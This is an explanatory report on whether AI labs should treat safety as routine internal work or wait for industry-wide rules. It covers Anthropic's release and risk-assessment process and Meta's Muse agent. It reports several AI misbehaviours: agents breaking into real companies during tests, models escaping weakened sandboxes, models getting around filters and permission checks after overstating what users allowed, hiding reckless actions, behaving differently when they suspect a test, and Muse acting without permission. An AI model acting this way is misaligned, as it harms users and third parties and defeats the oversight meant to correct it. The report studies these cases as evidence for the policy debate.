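# Should AI labs handle safety as routine internal work or wait for industry-wide rules?

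## The question and how it arose

At an AI company, safety work means finding out whether an AI model could do serious harm and making that harm less likely. Staff test the model, train it to behave as intended, add safeguards against misuse, and sometimes hold back its release. For most of the field's short history, the companies that build the strongest models have decided for themselves how much of this work to do. In September 2026, technology executives began to argue publicly about whether the companies should keep deciding this themselves or whether safety needs rules that bind them all at once.

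On Saturday 12 September, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, asked the whole industry to slow down together. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to one measure immediately and said that the others needed agreement among companies and between governments. Three days later Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, responded on X without naming Amodei. He wrote that Meta had delayed its Muse agent for several months to work on safety and security, without asking other companies to delay theirs. "We just did it as part of our day-to-day work," he wrote. Mathur (2026) quoted the post at length in *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*. On the same day Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips on which many of these models run, told the Dreamforce conference in San Francisco that the industry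 needed no new laws or regulations. Stanciuc (2026), in *"We don't need any new laws," Jensen Huang tells Dreamforce*, reported that Amodei had spoken earlier from the same stage.

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is watching. Most of the difficulty is in ensuring this when nobody is watching, because a customer can see whether an agent booked the right flight but not what it would do unchecked.

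Internal practice covers the safety steps that a lab chooses and can change by itself, even if outsiders perform them. Industry-wide rules are requirements that apply to all frontier labs, whether the labs agree on them or a legislature imposes them. Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026) reports that Amodei's immediate measure was to let outside assessors work inside Anthropic with access close to an employee's, including desks, badges and laptops. Zuckerberg, too, called independent evaluators industry best practice. Both arrangements are internal practice because a lab that invites evaluators can also send them away. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, likewise tests new models before release only if the developer hands them over. Anthropic did not hand over Claude Mythos 5.1, which a legal briefing on Mondaq described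 as a first for a major model.

### Why the argument came to a head in 2026

AI now does part of the research that produces its successors, which is called recursive self-improvement. Amodei dated the resulting acceleration to roughly the summer of 2026 and warned that it could outrun people's ability to understand and control the systems. Over the same months, AI agents, meaning models that carry out long tasks by themselves with access to computers and networks, caused real incidents. In July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into another AI company, Hugging Face, without being asked to. ITPro's *Dreamforce 2026 showed AI safety is the new big tech battleground* (2026) also lists incidents with agents from Anthropic and Meta, but adds that all three companies had worked with the same testing firm, so the cases are not fully independent. Amodei conceded that nobody was hurt and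 the economic damage was small, but thought that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults might take over the entire internet. Amodei also explained why a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when others first proposed one. Models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so researchers would have had little to study during the pause.

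The public quarrel built over about a week. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in the days before Amodei's essay and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) lists that accusation among the causes of the growing pressure for regulation. On Friday 11 September Joe Benton, who had already left an Anthropic safety team, published a warning that humanity might not survive the transition to advanced AI. Amodei's essay came out the next day. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind posted their support, and Altman and Hassabis had earlier published their own plans, which included central standards and outside testing. Zuckerberg's post and the speeches at Dreamforce followed on Tuesday the 15th.

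Governments responded differently. Mondaq reports that Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, promised to invite the main labs to discuss how the EU could support the effort. In Britain, a parliamentary committee on human rights called the existing legal framework for AI "patchy and confused" and asked for a new law. President Trump called the warnings a hoax. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, which helps enforce American competition law, was "deeply suspicious" of companies that sought exemptions from that law while lobbying for new regulation. He saw a risk that they were shutting out smaller competitors.

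Even so, Trump and six AI companies had signed a safety accord by the end of the month. In *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Mascellino (2026) described it as a voluntary text on internal controls, audits and board oversight. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) moved from asking for coordination to outlining a law.

### Four kinds of rule

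People who agree that labs need common rules can still want quite different things.

- A standard that companies agree among themselves. The signatories keep it because they said they would, and a company that never signed owes nothing. The September accord belongs here even though a president signed it too, since joining was voluntary.
- A self-regulatory organisation, which is an industry body that writes and enforces rules for its members under government supervision. American stockbrokers have long answered to one. A Chinese business site, in Huxiu's *三位AI巨头CEO同台辩论* (2026), reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had talked privately for weeks and had begun to discuss a standing safety body for the industry. This is thin evidence, a repost from a social media account, and a body with no government supervisor would in any case be a standard of the first kind with an office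 attached.
- A statute, which binds every company that it covers, willing or not. California and New York already require frontier developers to publish a safety framework, meaning a policy on which dangers the lab tests for and what it does when it finds them. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* contains a proposal for a federal law that would add regular reports on risk and a duty to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator.
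- An international agreement, under which states promise one another to hold their own companies to something. Amodei wants the United States and other democracies to try this with authoritarian governments, and admits that checking compliance would be hard. What existed by November was much more modest: the White House had taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting incidents.

A lab can take the same safety measure voluntarily, by agreement with other labs, or because the law requires it. *Coordinated Pausing*, an older policy paper, considers a developer that finds dangerous capabilities in a model and stops work on it, and describes four versions of this arrangement, from loosest to strictest. In the first, the pause is voluntary and backed only by public pressure. In the second, developers agree beforehand to pause under certain conditions. In the third, a single auditor tests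 the models of several developers, all of whom have agreed to pause if any one model fails. In the fourth, the law requires developers to run the tests and to pause if the results are bad. The engineers' work hardly differs between versions, but the consequences of backing out do, and so does the legal risk, because an agreement among competitors to hold back their products can break antitrust law.

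### What "waiting" means

Almost nobody wants labs to wait for industry-wide rules before working on safety, although the question is worded as if some people do. At Dreamforce, Amodei advised companies to examine their own record first when a rival has an accident. Huang, the firmest opponent of new rules among the speakers, told companies not to release a product whose safety they doubt, and to pace themselves until they are confident. Altman said OpenAI would bring in outside evaluators, much as Anthropic had promised to. So they all want labs to do safety work now, but they disagree about how much a lab can achieve alone and who should handle the rest.

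The usual reason for thinking that a lab cannot do everything alone is a collective action problem, in which all would gain if all held back, but each gains by going ahead. Suppose every lab would like another six months to study its newest model before building a stronger one. A lab that waits alone gives customers and investors a reason to go elsewhere, and if its rivals carry on, one of them builds the stronger model at about the same date anyway. Each lab therefore hurries, even if its staff would rather not. In a post quoted by the Associated Press, Benton described safety researchers who felt that their companies were "trapped in a race to build superintelligence" and that they could either stop and let less conscientious people take their place, or continue and risk a part in enormous harm. A rule that covered every lab would reduce the pressure to hurry, since a lab that slowed down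 would know that the others were slowing down too.

Not everyone accepts that labs are in this position. If customers prefer safe models, as Zuckerberg holds, a careful lab gains business and is not trapped. Amodei also believes that competition can encourage safety. In what he calls the race to the top, one lab's good practice attracts recruits and customers, and other labs copy it. But he thinks the opposite pressure is also "very real", and he now wants a law.

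With the collective action problem in view, three real forms of waiting come apart from the imaginary one.

A lab may make a conditional commitment, a safety promise that holds only if its rivals do the same, or lapses if they do not. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, reproduced an example from a market-leading company, which expected that it would "slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so too. Such a commitment can be a useful offer, because it assures rivals that they would not be stopping alone, but it can also serve as an excuse, since the condition may never be met. Altman, the head of OpenAI, leaned towards the second view. Financial Express' *'Trust us'* reports that at Dreamforce he objected, without naming a company, to firms that say "we will only be responsible if other companies are responsible". Zuckerberg criticized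 the same habit when he said that Meta "didn't call for everyone else to do this before we would".

A lab may instead take the safety measures it can manage now and leave the most burdensome ones to law. Amodei's plan roughly follows this approach. Working with embedded evaluators takes Anthropic some effort and reduces its privacy. Anthropic could lose its lead if it held back a stronger model while competitors sold theirs, so Amodei asked for coordination that would let labs gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Some kinds of coordination are legally doubtful unless the government permits them, so the plan included possible antitrust waivers. What a lab does now and what it leaves for later can also change. The outline that Amodei published in November has five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement,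 and pacing, which means slowing gains in capability so that safety work can keep up. Anthropic had by then begun to work with embedded evaluators, and Amodei said it had taken first voluntary steps towards the framework as a whole.

The remaining form comes from critics outside the labs, who do not count a company's self-chosen measures as safety until somebody else sets the standard. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, then asked who should do the pacing and whether the industry should police itself at all. Karpf pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race its chief executive wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Such critics do not ask the lab to stop its safety work in the meantime, but they refuse to take its word for what the work is worth. Huang can also be suspected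 of self-interest, since his customers would buy fewer chips if they trained models more slowly.

### Three views and five disputed points

The September exchange produced three views. Zuckerberg and Huang argue that each lab should make its own models safe as ordinary work. ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026) quotes Zuckerberg as saying that every lab has "the responsibility and incentive to move at the pace required". Amodei argues that labs should act alone where they can and seek common rules for the rest. Critics of both positions argue that only binding rules are enough, because a company can lower a standard it sets for itself.

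Much of the disagreement turns on matters that evidence can help to settle:

- whether competition and legal liability reward a lab for being safe, without which the first view loses its main support;
- how well labs have kept the safety promises they have already made;
- whether outsiders can check a lab's safety work, or can only confirm what the lab lets them see;
- whether rival labs can set common standards themselves, with antitrust law and their own mistrust in the way;
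- what the existing laws require and how long they took, since a rule that arrives several generations of models late may regulate the wrong thing.

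## Safety work inside a lab, from training to release

On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released one new model under two names. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5.2 has looser safeguards, so organisations must apply for direct access, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a safety framework whose version 3.4 took effect in July, sets out the procedure behind such a release. Anthropic adopted it voluntarily, and it binds no other company. Other frontier labs have their own frameworks, so the details below are specific to Anthropic.

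The process produces two kinds of document. A system card, published when a model is released, reports the tests on that model. A risk report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months, assesses the dangers of all its current models together and the strength of its safeguards. The employee in charge of carrying out the policy is called the Responsible Scaling Officer.

| Step | Who does it | What it produces | Can it stop a release? | Rhythm |
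|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming dangers, setting thresholds | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose, board approves | The policy | Only through later steps | Occasional |
| Testing abilities | Mostly Anthropic's staff, some outsiders | Scores, and a judgement on each threshold | Yes, if leaders judge the danger too great | Each model |
| Assessing alignment | Mostly Anthropic's staff, some outsiders | A rating of the risk from misbehaviour | Yes, if leaders judge the danger too great | Each model, with checks during training |
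| Blocking misuse | Safeguards staff | Filters and access rules | It can confine a model to vetted users | Daily |
| Securing the weights | Security staff | Access controls and logs | Not directly | Daily |
| Writing the risk report | In-house experts | The report | Through the sign-off | Every three to six months |
| Signing off | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | A decision | Yes | Occasional |
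| Watching use inside the company | Staff and AI monitors | Alerts and blocked actions | It mainly limits what staff can do | Daily |
| Monitoring after release, handling incidents | Staff and AI monitors | Fixes, notices to those affected | It can halt later tests and training | Daily, with bursts |

Zuckerberg's phrase "day-to-day work" fits the rows marked daily. Engineers tune filters and read logs much as they would for a payment system, and the work goes on without anyone having to make a brave decision. The gates come a few times a year, and the company loses sales when one holds back a release. Anthropic concedes in the policy that safety work "can be at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities". Zuckerberg's own example, Meta holding back its Muse agent for months, was a gate rather than daily work.

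### Dangers and thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a framework calls for stronger safeguards. Anthropic has four:

- Known chemical or biological weapons. The model could significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use one.
- New chemical or biological weapons, with effects on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. A well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the few hundred specialists whom it would otherwise have to recruit.
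- Sabotage by the AI itself. People rely heavily on the model and give it access to sensitive systems, and it is capable enough of acting alone and covertly that it could plausibly raise the odds of a later catastrophe.
- Automated research. The model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI has helped to double the rate of progress in a way that seems likely to lead to still faster progress.

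Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' gains in one. Suppose that in a normal year labs triple the computing power they use and their methods become three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold gain. At double the rate, the gain in one year would be 9 × 9, or 81-fold. Doubling each researcher's productivity would not necessarily achieve that.

None of the four rows is specifically for cyberattacks, although Anthropic tests for them and grades the results in tiers. This is a little odd, because cyber ability kept an earlier Mythos model from being released to the public.

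Since Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, crossing a threshold no longer automatically triggers a fixed list of controls. Each threshold now has two sets of measures: those Anthropic plans to take whatever its rivals do, and stricter ones it recommends for the whole industry but does not promise to follow alone. For sabotage, Anthropic mostly plans to describe its models' abilities, their tendencies and its monitoring in the risk reports. It expects to meet the stricter standard for sabotage too, but does not guarantee it.

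### Testing what the model can do

Anthropic saves snapshots of a model during training and can test any of them, though most published results come from the final one. It also keeps a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, so that testers can measure abilities that refusals might hide, such as how much information the model can give about a pathogen.

In one trial of Mythos 5.2, 16 participants used the model on a task involving bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Thirteen said they could not have finished within the allotted 16 hours without it. Graders estimated that experts would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the submissions unaided, up from 8.4 days for the earlier Opus 5.5. But no submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model tended to mistake small variations on existing work for new ideas. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not reached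 the threshold for new weapons. The blogger thezvi, who quotes these results from the system card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the conclusion but complained that Anthropic had not explained what result would have changed it.

The same complaint applies to cybersecurity. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic tested the model on 1,829 software flaws that others had already published. It rediscovered 89.6% of them, against 81.3% for Opus 5.5 with safeguards off. Nobody outside the company can tell from these percentages how close the model came to the next tier, which Anthropic reserves for models that can run novel cyber operations entirely by themselves.

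Anthropic used to specify its tests in advance. It stopped in October 2024 because a fixed test can miss a new danger or trigger a warning too early, and its staff now use all the evidence to argue that a model is far enough from a threshold. The change makes sense technically, since good tests go out of date within months. It also means that no preset test result determines whether a model has reached a threshold, and the people who decide work for the company that wants to sell the model.

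Much can depend on judgement in applying the threshold for automated research. Anthropic's policy applies when the company either observes or expects a doubling in the rate of progress. In the system card for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic stated that using the model inside the company did not double that rate. A few days earlier METR, an outside evaluator, had estimated the acceleration at 1.88 times, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.62 to 2.28. When METR reran its calculation 100 times with varied data, 32 of the runs gave a factor of two or more. The estimate was for a different internal model of similar ability, but thezvi argued that it left no room for a confident denial. The day after the release, Anthropic declared in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

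The announcement did not stop the release. Under the policy, it commits Anthropic to an outside review of any risk report that covers such a model and has significant redactions, and to demanding goals for security and record-keeping. During training, Anthropic had also limited the model's gains in a few skills that speed up AI development, such as designing better model architectures. Help Net Security reports that these skills stayed roughly level with Opus 5.5. Limiting a dangerous skill during training is a different kind of safeguard from testing for it afterwards, and is harder for outsiders to see.

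### Testing what the model is inclined to do

Alignment assessment examines whether a model causes harm that nobody requested, which is a separate question from whether it is able to cause harm. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers several kinds of evidence for Mythos 5.1, the previous version. An automated audit puts the model through many situations and scores its conduct. Staff search training records for signs that it cheated or wrote to please the grader. Researchers examine the model's internal activity, and other tests measure whether it can complete a hidden side task without a monitor noticing. Claude also reviews the assessment, which is odd but may catch mistakes.

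When Anthropic's staff used Mythos 5.1 for real work, monitors caught it getting around safety filters or broken permission checks, sometimes after it had overstated what the user had allowed. This happened in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored responses, and each time the model was trying to finish the user's task. Anthropic found no long-term deception. It also found that Mythos 5.1 was unusually good at controlling what appears in its written reasoning, which Anthropic took as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

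For Mythos 5.2 the most striking result comes from a sandbox, an enclosed computer environment that a model should not leave. Anthropic deliberately weakened the walls and set more than 1,800 tasks, most of which the model could solve only by escaping. Help Net Security gives the share of scenarios in which each model used credentials or files from outside:

| Model | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|
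| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

In 1,800 scenarios, 39% is about 700 breaches and 3.1% is about 56, a difference too large to be due to chance. If the scenarios are independent, the figures for Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each have a margin of error of about 0.8 percentage points, so those two models are level.

### What the 3.1% can show

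The figure shows that Mythos 5.2 overstepped far less often than Mythos 5 when given the same incentive. It does not measure the rate of misconduct in ordinary use, where containment is stronger and few tasks require a model to escape it, but where a model may also work for days with access to valuable systems.

Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were being tested. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in the real world harder to predict. A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test could pass its safety tests and still behave badly after release.

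Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity to examine transcripts from the automated audit, and a judge model scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model privately treated the situation as a test and that this affected a real choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema criticises Anthropic for barely estimating the direction or size of the effect that this awareness has on behaviour.

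The 3.1% breakout rate may be less reassuring if the model often recognises that it is being tested. Let *p* be the share of sandbox scenarios in which it does, and suppose that it never breaks out in those. Its rate in the others is then 3.1% / (1 − *p*). If *p* is 43%, the rate is 5.4%, which is still low, but if *p* is 90%, the rate is 31%, which is much less reassuring. The 43% comes from a different set of tests, so it may not apply to the sandbox.

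The same reasoning applies to the improvement since Mythos 5.1. Suppose that Mythos 5.1's suspicions did not affect its 21% result, and that Mythos 5.2 is just as prone to escape when it believes a situation is real. Suspicion could then explain the whole drop only if Mythos 5.2 recognised about 85% of the scenarios as tests and behaved perfectly in all of those. That is a high share, but it is possible because the tasks are peculiar. It is more likely that the model did improve, by an amount the test can't measure.

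A model may also behave worse when it believes it is in an exercise with nothing at stake. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a faulty setup had connected them to the open internet. Because a test score can overstate danger as well as understate it, Anthropic also uses monitoring during training, transcripts of work inside the company, research on the model's internals and outside tests. METR, Frontier Design and Britain's AI Security Institute all tested this model before its release. The institute had not received Mythos 5.1.

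Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations as low. It had raised that rating from "very low" to "low" for Mythos 5.1, citing greater uncertainty after the break-ins, and released the model anyway. A worse rating therefore does not stop a release unless leaders decide that it is bad enough.

### Safeguards against misuse and theft

Misuse safeguards are mostly software that Anthropic runs around the model. An October 2024 plan on its policy updates page (Anthropic, 2026) has four layers: rules on who gets access, classifiers (smaller AI models trained to spot dangerous content) that check requests and answers as they pass, slower checks that examine conversations afterwards, and a procedure for repairing the filters when someone gets around them. Outside experts also help the Safeguards team look for weak points, according to Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments*.

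In Fable 5.2, the classifiers block high-risk cyber tasks, such as writing code to exploit a flaw, and most biology research. An older, weaker Claude model answers those requests instead. The classifiers also block legitimate work, so engineers keep adjusting them. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, and Anthropic says the protection is just as strong. Better classifiers please customers and make the product safer, so this part of the work fits Zuckerberg's description well.

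A lab may withhold a model when its filters are not good enough. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but kept it from general release because the model could have given attackers unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser, as thezvi explains in *Claude Mythos*. thezvi knew of only one earlier model initially withheld from the public, OpenAI's GPT-2. Anthropic later released Mythos models to the public under the name Fable, after its engineers had built filters that restricted the most dangerous abilities and let the company sell most of the rest.

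Someone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can run it without the filters. Under Anthropic's 2024 plan, more than one person would have to authorise access to the weights, and that access would be temporary. The plan also included decoys, such as fake weights that would reveal an intruder. Anthropic described the plan as non-binding, though many of the measures were already in place.

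The policy's recommendations for the industry go further. They say that once AI can automate research, a lab should be able to protect itself against the best-equipped states and its own most privileged employees, including its chief executive. At that stage, Anthropic itself commits only to completing ambitious security research projects, not to achieving that level of security.

Customers can also copy a model without access to its weights by training another model on its answers. This is called distillation, and the copy may have the original's skills without its safeguards. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic's techniques in Fable 5.2 cut the data that such copiers collected by 90% to 99%.

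### The risk report and the signature

In-house experts write the risk report, and colleagues look for flaws in it. The report covers each serious danger, the evidence about the models' abilities and behaviour, the safeguards and the remaining risk, and it must explain why the benefits justify that risk. The sabotage section of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) presents an argument with eight claims. One is that severe, hidden misalignment across all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely. Another is that safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment existed. The argument clearly depends more on the former claim, which relies heavily on testing that is less reliable when a model suspects it is being tested. Anthropic lists this weakness among the report's limitations.

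When a new model comes out between reports, Anthropic amends its existing argument instead of starting again. For Mythos 5.2, it accepted that the model's greater covert abilities weakened several claims, but held that the conclusion had enough other support. thezvi thought the conclusion was probably right, but worried that if staff compare each model only with the previous one, many small changes could add up to a change they would never have accepted all at once.

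The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release can go ahead. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company. The board and the Trust must give explicit approval only when Anthropic justifies going ahead largely on the ground that other companies' models already pose similar dangers. The Trust can also demand an outside review of a risk report. Outside reviewers can publish objections, but the policy gives them no veto.

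Employees provide another check. At least 200 of them must receive the complete report, and staff can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously. The public gets a version with some passages removed, and since July Anthropic has had to disclose each removal.

### Why testing before public release comes late

A lab's staff use a new model before its customers do. Anthropic began using an early version of Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026, according to the summary *Claude Mythos Preview*, and published the model's system card on 7 April. A test scheduled just before public release would not have protected anyone inside the company during those six weeks.

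Several of the dangers in Anthropic's policy can arise between training and release. A thief can steal weights as soon as they exist. Automated research happens inside the lab by definition. Sabotage is also most plausible there, because a model helping to build its successor could interfere with the successor's training or with the evidence staff use to judge whether the successor is safe. Staff may also give a model more freedom than a customer would. *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, a post that quotes the card, reports that Anthropic often gave the model more powers and less supervision than it gave earlier models because this one seemed so reliable. On the rare occasions when the model failed, it sometimes took reckless measures to finish a task, and some earlier versions appeared to hide that they had done this.

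Anthropic therefore reviews models before staff begin to use them, and its risk reports cover some unreleased models. It must include an unreleased model if the model does large-scale research entirely by itself, or if Anthropic decides that the model could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than those it has already reported on. When such a model appears between reports, Anthropic has 30 days from that decision to publish an analysis, and by then the model may have been in use for some time. In November, when Mythos 5.2 was being released to the public, METR's estimate was already about another model in use at the company.

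Monitoring has to cover the time between reviews. Some systems block an action before it happens, and others scan records afterwards, but the records have had gaps. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), from the security blog ai.rud.is, discusses an incident involving a bypass of permission controls, in which Anthropic could not confirm its own account because it had no monitoring record. Scanning did not cover every employee or all use of sensitive computing clusters. Anthropic reports in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it has extended scanning to most other internal uses of its strongest agents, and that it is building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. Some work still goes unobserved, and the sabotage threshold is about capable models doing unobserved work.

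### After release

Once customers have the model, automated systems look for patterns of misuse across many requests, since someone can split a dangerous project into harmless-looking questions. Anthropic normally keeps business customers' data for 30 days for this purpose. It is also testing a system that runs the checks on some companies' own computers, so Anthropic doesn't need to store their data.

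Routine safety work becomes urgent when there is an incident. Anthropic found the first three break-ins by searching about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests, and disclosed them on 30 July 2026. The search had missed some tests with internet access. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, staff found a fourth break-in, from January, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those and found no further case of similar severity. Anthropic notified everyone affected.

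Evidence of a serious failure had been in Anthropic's own files for about seven months, during which the company released several stronger models. The failure occurred in a safety test, before release was under consideration. In response, Anthropic paused the riskier training environments for unreleased models for several weeks while it built a new monitor. It reports that most of this training has resumed, but some high-risk environments remain closed until staff can review them by hand.

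## The case for each lab acting on its own

Anthropic decided on its own to pause that training. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that OpenAI also reported slowing part of its training to improve safety after the summer's incidents. Neither company waited for a law or an agreement with its rivals. Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang think labs can handle safety in general this way and see no need for a common rule.

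### Zuckerberg's reasons

ETV Bharat's *AI భద్రత కోసమే 'Muse' లాంఛ్ వాయిదా* (2026) reproduces Zuckerberg's post of 15 September in full. Zuckerberg first argues that because people "won't want to use agents that are misaligned with them", a lab that neglects alignment will lose business. This is more plausible for agents than for chatbots. A chatbot that misreads a request wastes a minute, but an agent with access to someone's email and credit card may write to the wrong person or buy the wrong thing. Zuckerberg therefore counts alignment as a capability and expects it to become one of the main differences between products. If he is right, labs need not hold back capabilities until alignment catches up, because improving alignment also improves the product.

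Corporate buyers may be starting to favor more careful labs. After agents from three labs broke out of their test environments in the summer, the industry analyst Patrick Moorhead said that security was becoming more important when companies choose technology suppliers (quoted in Osmonbekov, 2026, *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit*). This is one analyst's impression, and it doesn't show how much business a careless lab would lose.

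Zuckerberg also argues that a lab whose model causes harm faces "significant liability", so it has reason to prevent harm even where customers would never notice. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, made the same point and tied it to the institutions of democratic countries. Their position therefore relies on courts to award damages after harm occurs, not on regulators to approve models beforehand.

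Each lab also controls its own schedule. Zuckerberg told NBC News that a lab which sees a problem should "just take the time that you need internally", according to The Express Tribune's *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026). This lets a lab match the length of a delay to the problem. A common six-month pause would be too long for a lab with a minor bug and too short for one whose model had learned to deceive its testers.

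A lab can also hire outside evaluators without its rivals' consent. Zuckerberg wrote that Meta's AI division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, already uses them in several areas "because it helps produce better work", and that other labs "can just do this too". Asianet Newsable's *META's Zuckerberg, Wang Push Back On Calls To Slow AI Progress* reports that Wang went further. He wanted labs to have strong governance during both training and deployment, including independent oversight of the safety criteria for launching a model. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors even though "no one was forcing" it to, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

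The post ends by discussing the balance of power, which Zuckerberg had covered at length in an August essay, *The Future is for Everyone*. PPC Land's *Zuckerberg's 6,500-word AI letter never mentions advertising once* quotes the essay's main premise, "Humanity is not a monoculture." People want different things, so no single model can be aligned with all of them, and Zuckerberg would rather have many powerful systems in many hands than one benevolent one. Anyone who accepts this has a reason to distrust a central body that sets the pace for all labs, even a well-intentioned one. But the premise is about whose values a model should follow, so it has less bearing on the break-ins, since hardly anyone wants an agent to hack an outside company during a test.

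### What Meta delayed, and what it fixed

Meta's Muse is a personal agent that can send email, book travel and shop for its user. Vishal Shah, the company's vice president of AI products, told Reuters that Meta put off the launch in April because it needed more time to improve security (BOL News, *Meta launches AI agent that can send emails, make payments*). Meta released Muse in the United States on 8 September. Shah said the extra work had helped Muse "cross the threshold" of safety that Meta required, but that nobody could guarantee it would never make a mistake.

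In June, Meta hired three founders and other staff of Virtue AI, which makes security tools for AI. Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* (2026) links the hires to Meta's concern about the security of agents. Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, had experienced the danger herself. She had given OpenClaw, the agent on which Meta modelled Muse, access to her email, and it deleted files from her Mac.

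In its launch statement, Meta (2026) described the finished protections but not the faults that had caused the delay, so outsiders cannot tell which of them date from those months. They work roughly as follows:

- Each user's agent runs on its own virtual machine, a simulated computer in Meta's cloud that other people's agents cannot reach.
- A second agent, Sentinel, runs on the same machine but apart from Muse. When Muse proposes an action that involves the internet or a connected service, Sentinel allows it, blocks it or asks the user.
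- Muse can use a stored password or payment card without seeing it.
- Muse asks before it sends an email or makes a purchase, and the user can read a record of everything it has done and plans to do.

A version that encrypts the whole machine with a key held only by the user was planned but not yet released. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) also reports that Meta's executives worried that people who have to approve every small step will start approving without reading. As a compromise, Muse carries out low-risk tasks without asking again once the user has authorised them. A product team can adjust this kind of detail after watching people use the agent, while a regulator would struggle to get it right from outside.

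Muse still had faults when it came out. Employees testing it had already reported that it once got around its restrictions and exposed a user's iCloud photos, according to BOL News. The Straits Times' *Not a-Muse-d! As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent* reports that by November Reuters had reviewed more than two dozen internal posts about unwanted behaviour. Muse had booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without permission and had sent one employee bank balances that were not his. Reuters could not establish whether the balances belonged to someone else or Muse had made them up. Meta called the examples isolated incidents and said many of the apparent mix-ups were fabrications by the model, which the company had already dealt with.

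In another case, Muse read messages from Signal, an encrypted messaging service. Testers working with Reuters reproduced this on an Apple laptop and on an Android phone, where Muse used its permission to see notifications. Meta says that people grant such permissions explicitly, but the employee who first noticed the problem did not remember doing so. Sentinel seems a poor defence here because it mainly controls what Muse sends and does, and the problem was what Muse could read. The delay probably made Muse safer, since a separate gatekeeper and hidden passwords are sensible precautions, but nobody outside Meta can say how much safer without figures from before and after.

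Meta's published safety reports cover the Muse Spark model that powers the agent, not the agent itself. Meta released the model in April, the same month it held the agent back. The *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026) concludes that safeguards had reduced catastrophic risks to acceptable levels. Meta assesses three such risks under its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of control. The next version, Muse Spark 1.1, reached the framework's "high risk" level when Meta tested it without safeguards. According to Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), added protections brought the remaining risk down to "moderate or lower", and Meta released the model in July.

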